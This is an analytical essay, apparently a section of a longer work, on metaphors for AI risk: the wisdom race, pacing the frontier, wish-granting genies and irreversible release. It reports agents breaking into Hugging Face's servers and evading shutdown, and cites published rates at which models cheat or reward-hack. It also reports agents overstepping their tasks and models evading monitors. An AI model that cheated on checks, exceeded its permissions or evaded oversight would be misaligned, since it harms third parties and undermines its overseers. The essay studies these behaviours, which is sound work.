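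The letter did suggest writing shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Lawmakers could also have used the six months to decide who is liable for what, which doesn't require an advanced model. But Amodei's point about research is a serious problem for Tegmark's metaphor. Runners in a race move separately, while much of what people know about making AI safe comes from studying AI that is already powerful. If that continues, nobody can get all the wisdom first, and the practical question is how long to study each generation of models before training the next.

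*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automated development of AI. The employees wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow down, which they said nobody then had, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

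### A law that takes a year

Recent measurements give a rough idea of how fast AI's power is growing. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face agents, also measures models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks.

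Suppose lawmakers design a law for today's systems, and it takes effect 12 months later. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons double 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 times in that period, and 2 to the power of 3.33 is about 10. The law would therefore apply to systems with horizons about ten times as long. If it takes 24 months, the factor is about 100. The last column of the table uses a doubling time of seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to early 2025.

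| Time the law takes | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Horizon, starting from 27 hours | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 times | About 270 hours, or 7 working weeks | 3 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | About 2,700 hours, or more than a working year | 11 times |

A law can easily take more than two years to take effect. The European Commission proposed its new product liability rules in September 2022, and they apply from December 2026. That law may still age well, because its test of what the public is entitled to expect does not depend on how long a task the product can complete. The illustration is a better warning about laws that rely on fixed technical thresholds.

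### Why task length is not power

An AI system's power depends partly on which tasks it does, so AI will not necessarily be 100 times as powerful in two years. A model that spends a hundred hours tidying up old code is less dangerous than one that finds a flaw in a bank's software in ten minutes. Power also depends on what people let a system access and how many copies they run. About 700 agents took part in the attack in the Hugging Face case, and a time horizon describes only one of them.

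The tasks are also unlike most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR had acknowledged in its original set of tasks. A computer could score every task, none involved dealing with other agents, and very few penalized mistakes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, which makes it easy to train models by reward.

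In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the code might need only a tenth as long. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's trend implied, which casts doubt on the growth rates in the table as well as the starting point.

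"Power" in Tegmark's sense is several quantities, and they do not rise together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies compare models by their perplexity before the later stages of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's models hardly improved by this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In the same period, the length of the tasks that models could complete grew from minutes to hours.

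Wisdom is even harder to measure. One could count safety researchers or laws, but a country might pass many bad laws. In the public radio article, Tegmark's list of what wisdom requires includes safety research, a weapons treaty, sharing the wealth from AI and deciding what sort of future people want. Nobody can add these together, so nobody can say whether the total is growing faster than a time horizon. Nobody can therefore tell whether power or wisdom is ahead until the race has been lost, and Tegmark argues that people must not wait that long.

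Narrower questions can be answered, such as how long a company takes to regain control of its own agents. At OpenAI, about nine weeks passed between the first warning in May and the discovery of the last running copy of the models in July. A company could set a target for this time, and others could see if it missed.

### Who runs, and who "we" are

Tegmark explains the growth of technology as breakthroughs enabling other breakthroughs, which leaves out the people who pay for them. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, and judged that help from AI itself probably accounted for most of the change by October 2026. This is the self-sustaining growth that Tegmark described. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. To the extent that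 they are right, technology's power is growing fast because investors and managers keep putting more into it, and they could slow it by putting in less.

In Tegmark's essay, wisdom belongs to a collective "we" who invented fire alarms, get to choose humanity's future and will all win if wisdom does. This wording gives a duty to everyone, and so to nobody in particular. It also leaves out the conflict behind safer cars, which came about because somebody lost an argument, not because carmakers collectively realised the wisdom of seat belts. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry's neglect of safety in 1965, and the next year Congress passed a law that allowed the government to set safety standards for new cars.

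Tegmark is more specific about why wisdom lags. Following Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, he blames bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, like the two hasty developers in the prisoner's dilemma. He wants stronger incentives for those who develop, control and use technology. This explanation is much more useful than the race metaphor because it points to identifiable people and to incentives that a government could change. It also implies that competition between companies and states is one of the main reasons wisdom lags.

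In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute how much the speed of the technology matters. They agree that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in capability. A hospital has to buy a system, check it, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible before the system can help or harm any patient. On this view, institutions largely control how fast the technology can go, so they are not simply trailing behind it. The researchers still want institutions to reform, and they call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

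The behavior of businesses gives this some support. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take a skilled person about 16 hours, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argued that such results alone would not persuade American companies to hand over control.

The argument is strong for jobs and medicine, where an effect depends on somebody adopting the technology. It is much weaker for harms that can reach people who haven't adopted it. For example, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers even though Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's research model. AI companies also adopt AI faster than other organisations do, and they use it to build more AI. Kapoor and colleagues take this seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence.

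### Slowing one runner

In two essays from autumn 2026, Dario Amodei accepts the wisdom race in almost Tegmark's terms. The September essay calls for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, and proposes a law instead. Among other things, the law would forbid using a new model much more capable than its predecessors to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. It would also let the government block models that cross certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

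Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial in this industry because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Associated Press, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

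Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians, which come from a model with very wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Anthropic is doing it | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
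| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | Proposed as law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

A six-week delay becomes a setback of only a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true setback would be slightly longer than the model's estimate. In the earlier illustration, if a measure set the whole trend back by two months, horizons would be about 7 times as long as today's, instead of 10 times, by the time a law that took a year was in place. A three-day setback would make almost no difference.

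The two sides disagree widely about how much delay is enough, which depends on how fast wisdom grows. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, which would require a deal with China, and wants the United States to pause now to negotiate one. Anthropic's steps so far are tiny by either standard, though Amodei presents them only as first steps.

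Olle Häggström rejects the idea of pacing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he describes a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first compared Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He says the driver needs to stop. This follows if the fog never lifts, but Amodei believes that it is lifting, because researchers understand more about their models every year. A driver who expects to soon see further has a reason to go slowly instead of stopping. The two metaphors therefore rest on different factual assumptions about how quickly safety research is improving, and neither contains any evidence for them.

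Amodei also describes competition on safety as a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. In Tegmark's terms, Anthropic is speeding up the growth of both power and wisdom, and it is far from clear which it speeds up more.

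Any rule about pace also needs something to measure. A law could apply the race metaphor directly by requiring safety improvements to match each gain in capability, but regulators would have to decide what counts as a match. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which can at least be measured, although companies can partly get around a cap by finding methods that need less of it.

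Outsiders also have to be able to check the measurements. In the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one. Amodei would place independent evaluators inside the companies and give them roughly the access of an employee. Early experience shows that the value of this access to the public depends heavily on what the evaluators may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outsiders study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

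## The genie that grants the wish as worded

The genie metaphor describes what an AI system does once somebody has given it a task, whereas the two race metaphors describe how fast AI develops. In the usual story, a person makes a wish, a powerful servant fulfils it as worded, and the person regrets it. The wisher stands for a user or programmer, the wish for an instruction or goal, and the servant for the AI. If this mapping holds, an AI system can do great harm without malice or malfunction, and giving it more power makes matters worse. Most of the stories blame the wisher for greed or careless wording, and nobody in them asks who made the genie.

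### From the monkey's paw to King Midas

By 1960, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, was using such stories to explain the dangers of computers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) retells "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a dried paw grants its owner three wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, is giving the family £200.

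Wiener's industrial example was more mundane and more likely. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win by those rules while sacrificing the country's survival.

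These examples depend on speed as much as on wording. People usually get what they want by comparing results with what they expected and changing course. They can't do this with a machine that acts too fast to interrupt, so Wiener wrote that its purpose had better be what we "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that he would hate to ride in a self-steering car on its first trial unless it had a handle for taking over when he was heading for a tree. He thought fail-safe devices were useful against dangers people already understood, but of very little value against those nobody had recognised.

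Genies in the old stories are rather poor examples of literal-mindedness. Wiener's 1960 paper lists the genie and the fisherman from the *Arabian Nights* among its tales of literal magic, but that genie grants no wish and has vowed to kill whoever frees him. Aladdin's genie builds the palace that Aladdin had in mind. The monkey's paw and King Midas are better examples. Midas asked the god Dionysus to make everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. Schneier and Raghavan write that Midas starved, but in Ovid's version the god takes pity and lets him wash the gift off in a river. Few people who cite Midas mention that he could undo his wish.

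*Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, notes that Wiener had anticipated much of the forum's worry about AI. The best-known statement of that worry is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", which replaced the genie with a machine that understands nothing. His "Outcome Pump" makes some outcomes more probable than others. Its owner uses a wheelchair and cannot rescue his mother from a burning building. The pump cannot take requests in English, so he shows it her photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. A gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

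The son wanted his mother alive, unhurt and not terrified. He would have given up the family dog to save her, but not another person's life. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." *Value is complex and fragile*, a popular retelling, makes the same point with the example of baking a cake. A mind with a different history from ours would have to be told not to use squid, gamma radiation, Toyotas or an endless list of other things.

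Whether the pump causes an explosion depends on how strongly it favours distance, though. Far more people leave burning buildings with a firefighter's help than in an explosion, so a pump that only mildly favoured distance would usually produce a firefighter. Bizarre solutions become the usual result when the owner asks for as much distance as possible.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made "genie" a technical term. It sorts very capable AI by the kind of job it does:

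- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign pursues a broad aim in the world without waiting for orders.

In this scheme, a chatbot that recommends a flight is a weak oracle, and an AI agent that books one is a genie. An agent with standing orders to keep a company's travel costs down is close to being a sovereign. Bostrom's genie need not take commands literally. He thought a good one would work out what its user meant, as a butler would, and could preview the results for the user before acting. The pause between commands allows some of Wiener's feedback, but it doesn't help if the first command does the damage.

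Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, prefers Midas to the genie and calls this the King Midas problem. He described it mathematically in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. If a system optimises something that depends on n variables, but its objective includes only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values because doing so doesn't lower its score. If people care about one of those other variables, they may hate the result.

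### The cheapest flight

For example, a user asks an AI agent to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the agent finds three plans.

| Plan | Price | What the price leaves out | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a direct flight | $400 | Nothing | $400 |
| B: a flight with a long layover | $320 | A layover the user would pay $150 to avoid | $470 |
| C: a free ticket obtained by fraud | $0 | $10,000 of harm | $10,000 |

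The plans rank C, B, A by the wording of the request, but in the reverse order by the user's interest. Other people bear much of the $10,000, but a user with ordinary morals cares about that, and may also be contacted by the police. The request mentioned only the price, so the agent treats comfort and honesty as things it can sacrifice.

A weak agent would do less harm with the same request. One that looked at a single airline's website might find only Plan A, and the user would be happy with it. A better agent compares every airline and finds Plan B, which leaves the user $70 worse off than Plan A. An agent that also knows how to fake a payment finds Plan C, which is $9,600 worse. The request is worded the same way in all three cases, so the added harm comes only from the agent's better search.

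Each repair to the instruction covers one omission that somebody has thought of. If the user makes the obvious repair and forbids fraud, the agent picks Plan B, which is still wrong. If the user adds that a layover counts as $150, the agent chooses Plan A until it finds a direct flight for $310 that leaves at four in the morning. If the user would pay $120 to avoid getting up for that flight, its full cost is $430, and the agent has chosen wrongly again.

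Repairing an instruction is still worthwhile. Forbidding fraud cut the loss from $9,600 to $70, which a traveller can tolerate. Yudkowsky's demand for an entire morality makes sense where forgetting one item could be catastrophic, but it is excessive for most errands.

Russell's remedy, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is to build machines that are unsure what people want and so have a reason to ask. Suppose the agent has ruled out fraud and thinks there is a 50% chance that this user minds layovers. If it cannot ask, it books Plan B, because the expected cost of 320 + 0.5 × 150 = $395 is just below Plan A's $400. If it asks first, it books Plan A for a user who minds and Plan B for one who doesn't, at an average cost of 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 320 = $360.

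Asking is therefore worth $35, so the agent should ask unless the interruption would bother the user more than losing $35. If the agent were already 95% sure that the user hates layovers, asking would save only $4 on average, and it should book Plan A without asking. A good assistant might ask once about layovers but would never ask about fraud. This all assumes that the agent treats the user's losses as its own.

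### The Genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (July 2026), Schneier and Raghavan proposed measuring the gap between what people ask of an AI system and what it does. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, economists' measure of inequality. The Genie coefficient has no formula yet. It is a plan for a family of tests, because a coding agent and a legal agent fail in different ways.

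Schneier and Raghavan start from ordinary speech, where nobody says everything they mean. If you ask a friend for coffee, they don't bring you a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup. Schneier and Raghavan borrow an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. More careful wording can't rule out every such misreading, since the list of exceptions is endless. People manage because a competent listener can usually guess what the speaker means, and asks when a guess isn't good enough.

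Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie takes the request literally and delivers something the user never wanted, such as changing their phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. A "golem" genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague, delivers what the user wanted but causes collateral damage. When asked for a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers in the online queue. In the flight example, Plan B is a Dionysus failure and Plan C is a golem failure, though Schneier and Raghavan note that one failure can be both.

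Schneier and Raghavan's September essay, *AIs as Modern Genies*, mentions an AI agent that looks like a real golem. It reportedly got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The user may have been delighted to jump the queue, in which case a measure of the gap between the user's wishes and the agent's conduct would miss the problem.

Schneier and Raghavan judge a result by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. This deals with some of the problem, because a reasonable person does not take "get me into the class" to include throwing somebody out. But people have to make this judgement, and they will differ. Schneier and Raghavan themselves say that two people misunderstand each other more often the further apart they are in age and culture.

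To score an agent, testers would put it in a walled-off copy of a real system, give it tools it could misuse, and include some tasks with no honest solution. They would run the same model in several harnesses (also called scaffolds) to see which limits control its behaviour. They would judge the agent by its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also check that it gets the work done, because an agent that refused every task or asked endless questions would otherwise get a perfect score. The score would exclude ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, and prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions.

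Counting failures without weighting them by harm can make the more harmful agent look safer. Suppose one agent books an unwanted layover in 20% of its runs, at a cost of $70 each time, and another commits a $10,000 fraud in 1% of its runs. The first agent fails twenty times as often, but its average harm is $14 per run, compared with $100 for the second.

Clive Robinson, who often comments on Schneier's blog, compared the walled-off test to checking a gun safe by leaving it on the floor with a loaded gun inside and a curious toddler in the room. OpenAI had thought its models were in a closed environment when they broke into Hugging Face, so anyone who builds a Genie test will need stronger isolation than OpenAI had.

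*The Genie Problem* (2026), from the programmer's newsletter EHO Musings, disputes the diagnosis. Schneier and Raghavan had described how the developer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar. While he was away, it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and started a web server. The newsletter asks why anyone had let it do so. Its alternative would be to tell the agent to find the cause first and propose the smallest fix, then approve a change of perhaps three lines. On this view, the fault lies in giving an agent authority without supervising it, and a useful test would record whether the agent asks before taking a consequential step.

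That is easier to score than a stranger's intentions, although somebody still has to decide which steps are consequential, which the newsletter admits is hard. The method suits a programmer at the screen but does much less for someone who uses an agent to avoid being there. The newsletter is also unfair in saying that Schneier and Raghavan rely only on clear requests and a well-behaved model, because they call the harness a place for "real interventions" and want policies to require whichever limits work.

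### Whether the genie misunderstands or does not care

Current models usually understand what people mean, so the September essay's claim that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible is out of date as a general description. A leading model that reads "find me the cheapest flight" can say at once that the user does not want a stolen ticket. If agents still take shortcuts that no user would want, the cause may be something other than misunderstanding.

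A common objection to Yudkowsky's story was that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. Rob Bensinger answered in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", that an AI pursues the goal its programmers actually gave it, mistakes included, and can do so while understanding perfectly well that they would have preferred another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works and Bensinger later did, has drawn a parallel with humans, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway.

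Matthew Barnett reopened the question in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), after OpenAI released GPT-4. He separated the problem of specifying what people value in a form a computer can use from the problem of making an AI pursue it. He argued that MIRI's researchers used to present both as hard, but that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer nearly as sound as an average person's. It also generally did what its users intended. He partly shared a view then going round, which he summarised as language models being "safe-ish genies".

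Barnett's strongest evidence is a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, though he did not claim that anyone had solved the problem of making an AI pursue human values.

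Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the hidden complexity of wishes matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and an accurate prediction does not put it there. Another critic wrote that using GPT-4 as a machine's conscience is like having the machine dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Barnett's defenders objected that a stranger on the phone could not follow a very clever machine's plans, whereas a language model can be part of the machine that makes them. Someone else asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them.

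Barnett is right about the wording. The Outcome Pump could not take instructions in English, so it needed a photograph and a distance. A reader of the September essay suggested telling an agent not to do things that no reasonable person would want, and a current model can understand that instruction well. Barnett also quotes a MIRI researcher who concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language this well so early.

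But Yudkowsky's reply still holds, because a model can know what an instruction means and not act on it. Both sides would expect a model to talk knowledgeably about right and wrong, so testing which side is right requires watching what agents do when they could take a shortcut.

### How often models cheat

Three organisations have published measurements of cheating by AI models. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. One of its 17 tests covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in how its work is judged, without completing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists some of the results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for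 cheating in its tests of hacking ability, running each model 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Test | What counts as cheating | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Getting a good result without doing the task, in 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%; Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
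| CheatBench, October 2026 | Shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work | Claude Opus 5.5 11%; Muse Spark 1.3 39%; Gemini and DeepSeek 75%; Grok 78% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules | Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%; GPT-5.5 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%; GPT-5.4 14.1% |

Misunderstanding cannot easily explain the range of cheating rates in Gray Swan's results. The model that cheated most did so nearly eighty times as often as the one that cheated least, and the models do not differ that much in how well they follow English. AISI's figures suggest the same. The differences between its three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance, so there is no clear sign that cheating fell as the models got better at understanding instructions.

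Training is a more likely cause. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI concluded cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", and not by capability alone. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan explains that if a developer rewards a model for passing a check, the model can learn to pass it without doing the work. The programmer Kent Beck, who calls his coding agents genies, also blames incentives when the agents report flattering results. In *Genie Fight*, he has one agent improve a program and a separate one measure it, and the two can't communicate.

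AISI thinks some of the cheating may be genuine misunderstanding. When it asked models about their shortcuts afterwards, they called the shortcuts wrong less than half the time and often said the rules allowed them. Misunderstanding is plausible in a hacking test, where the task is to break into computers and a model could take the scoring computer for another target. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb the cheating, as it would if the agent had misread the rules.

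Other evidence counts against the idea that AI systems break rules innocently. Schneier and Raghavan cite research in which AI systems under pressure used tools that their instructions prohibited. Mazeika thinks that some models have learned in training to evade monitors. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents refused to join in, although nearly all the agents came from the same model, so that model was evidently able to recognize that something was wrong. The most likely explanation is a mixture of confusion where the rules are unclear and something closer to indifference where they are clear.

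"Doesn't care" is also too simple for most of these models. A genie that cared only about the wording would take every shortcut the wording allowed. A model that cheats in 4.1% of runs chose not to in the other 95.9%, assuming it noticed that it could. The literal genie is a fair picture of a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs, but a poor one of a model that cheats in 0.8%.

Even low rates add up. Gray Swan says the rate to aim for is very close to zero, because agents meet such temptations many times a day. If an agent met 20 a day, each independent of the others and as tempting as those in the test, a rate of 0.8% would give it a 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%, chance of cheating at least once in a day, and about 55% over a five-day week. At 4.1%, the chances would be about 57% and 98%. Gray Swan chose its scenarios to expose cheating, so ordinary office work may well be less tempting.

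These rates vary too much between tests to treat any of them as a fixed trait of a model. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on one test and scored 11% on another. OpenAI's models took the four lowest places in Gray Swan's ranking. On CheatBench, however, the only model that scored below 39% was Anthropic's, so OpenAI's models did much worse there if the Center for AI Safety included them, as it presumably did. Newer versions may explain part of the difference, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after CheatBench's results. The tests also used different temptations.

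Gray Swan's test also differs from the Genie coefficient. It detects agents that get a good result without doing the task, but Plan B and Plan C both do the task, because the user gets to Lisbon. The agent that emptied a place in the gym class also did its task. AISI's wider definition would cover the fraud if the tester had prohibited it, but it would still not cover the layover.

### Who answers for the wish

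In the folk tales, the wisher bears the consequences of the wish, and whoever grants it, such as Dionysus, is not held responsible. Schneier and Raghavan use the same tales to argue for the opposite rule, that a user should be responsible only for the "plain intent" of a request. If the system violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, they write, "that's the AI's misbehavior, not the user's". They compare this to *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires.

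Chris Heinz, a reader of Schneier's blog, objected at once. He estimated that AI agents fail 10 to 15% of the time and argued that, because everybody knows they are unreliable, whoever chooses to use one is responsible for the result. A construction company that builds a bridge from steel with a 10 to 15% collapse rate can't excuse itself by saying it never meant the bridge to fall.

The two sides are partly talking about different branches of law. A guilty mind matters when a court decides whether to convict someone of a crime, but Heinz's builder has to pay for the bridge because he was careless, whatever he intended. So the plain-intent rule is sensible for punishment but much too generous for compensation. Somebody who asked for the cheapest flight should not go to prison for Plan C. Whether they should pay part of the $10,000 depends on how much care they took, such as whether they gave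 the agent a credit card with no limit.

Blaming "the AI's misbehavior" also leaves open who should pay for the damage, because an AI system has no money. If the user does not pay, the loss must fall on the company that trained the model, the company that built the harness, or the victim. The genie metaphor makes this easy to overlook because a lamp has no manufacturer. Heinz's comparison is better in this respect, since the builder bought the steel from a mill and could seek compensation from it if it had sold bad steel as sound. Model makers bear a large share of the blame, given the evidence that training shapes cheating. However, Europe's new product liability rules would not help the airline defrauded in Plan C, because it is a company.

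The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested that, where possible, the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that principle, the developer is mainly responsible for Plan C, because users can't retrain a model and the developer can discourage fraud for all its customers at once. The user is mostly responsible for Plan B, because only the user knows how much they hate layovers, unless the agent never gave them a chance to say so. A spending limit is easy for the user to set, so a user who left it off has a weaker complaint about a large bill.

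Published cheating rates make it harder for users to claim they didn't know a model might cheat. Someone who lets a model with a 62.8% rate work unattended, when one with a 0.8% rate is on sale, begins to look like the builder who uses bad steel. This comparison will be stronger once the tests agree with one another.

The plain-intent rule has a more serious weakness, which is that users could hide behind it when they expect an agent to misbehave. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener described people who want machines partly to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision, and compared this to putting some blank cartridges among the live ones given to a firing squad. He wrote that the slave of the lamp never reproves his master, even with a questioning glance. A ticket tout, for example, might know that an agent jumps queues, politely ask it for 200 tickets, and point to the plain intent of his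 request when the concert hall complains. A fair rule would have to exclude users who knew what the agent was likely to do, or who kept what it took.

Some harm may come from users who did nothing unreasonable. A reader of Schneier and Raghavan's essay in The Guardian imagined a million people who each give an agent an instruction with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a destructive hack. On average, one of them will cause a hack. That person has no guilty mind and perhaps no savings, so the victim may get nothing. The reader wondered about compulsory insurance. If the hack did $5 million of damage, each user's share of the expected harm would be $5, which most people could afford. Insurers would also have a reason to find out how often each agent cheats before setting prices.

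## The genie that cannot be put back in the bottle

In the wish stories, the genie does harm by carrying out a request, which is an argument for better instructions or for a servant that checks what its master meant. In another familiar story, the harm begins when somebody lets the genie out of its bottle. That story implies that the release can't be undone, and it hardly matters what anyone asks the genie to do.

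The American investor Warren Buffett applied the metaphor to AI in a well-known comment at the May 2024 annual meeting of his company, Berkshire Hathaway. Fox Business' *Warren Buffett compares AI to nuclear weapons, warns of scamming potential* reports him saying that people had let a genie out of the bottle when they developed nuclear weapons, and that he didn't know any way to get it back in. He called AI "somewhat similar" and said it was "part way out of the bottle". Quartz quotes him as adding that AI was going to be "done by somebody", and that people might wish they had never seen this genie, or it might do wonderful things. He also admitted that he knew nothing about AI.

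The genie that grants wishes is easy to confuse with the genie that cannot be put back in the bottle. Mint explained Buffett's genie as the first kind, and took him to mean that AI resembles nuclear weapons because it can do whatever anyone asks. But Buffett was talking about an invention that people could not undo, however obedient it was. His phrase "part way" also fits the story badly, since a genie is normally either in the bottle or out of it. "Part way" suggests there is still time to close the bottle, whereas "done by somebody" suggests that trying would be useless.

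In the *Arabian Nights*, unlike in the saying, the genie does go back into its jar. It has vowed to kill the fisherman who freed it, so he says he cannot believe that anything so big ever fitted inside. The genie climbs in to prove it, and he shuts the lid. Pandora's box is a better image of a release that cannot be undone. In the Greek poet Hesiod's version, Pandora opens a jar (a later translator made it a box), diseases and sorrows scatter across the world, and only hope stays inside. The genie is a fair picture of an AI system that one company runs on its own computers, while Pandora's diseases are closer to a file that thousands of people have copied. In both stories the blame falls on whoever opened the container, and neither story includes people who go on selling what came out.

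### Two opposite lessons

The genie metaphor treats the release of AI as irreversible, and it can support opposite policies depending on whether the speaker thinks that release has already happened. Someone who thinks it hasn't can argue for tests, licences or a ban, because all the precautions have to come beforehand. If the genie is already out, restraint looks pointless, and the sensible course is to adapt or to make sure that one's own country has the most powerful AI.

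How much care to take before releasing a model depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the release. Suppose a company has a new model that is 90% likely to be safe. If it is safe, it will bring benefits worth $100 million. If it is unsafe, criminals will use it to do $25 million of damage a month for two years, until defenders finish repairing vulnerable software, for a total of $600 million. More tests would show whether the model is safe, but the delay would cost $10 million in lost benefits.

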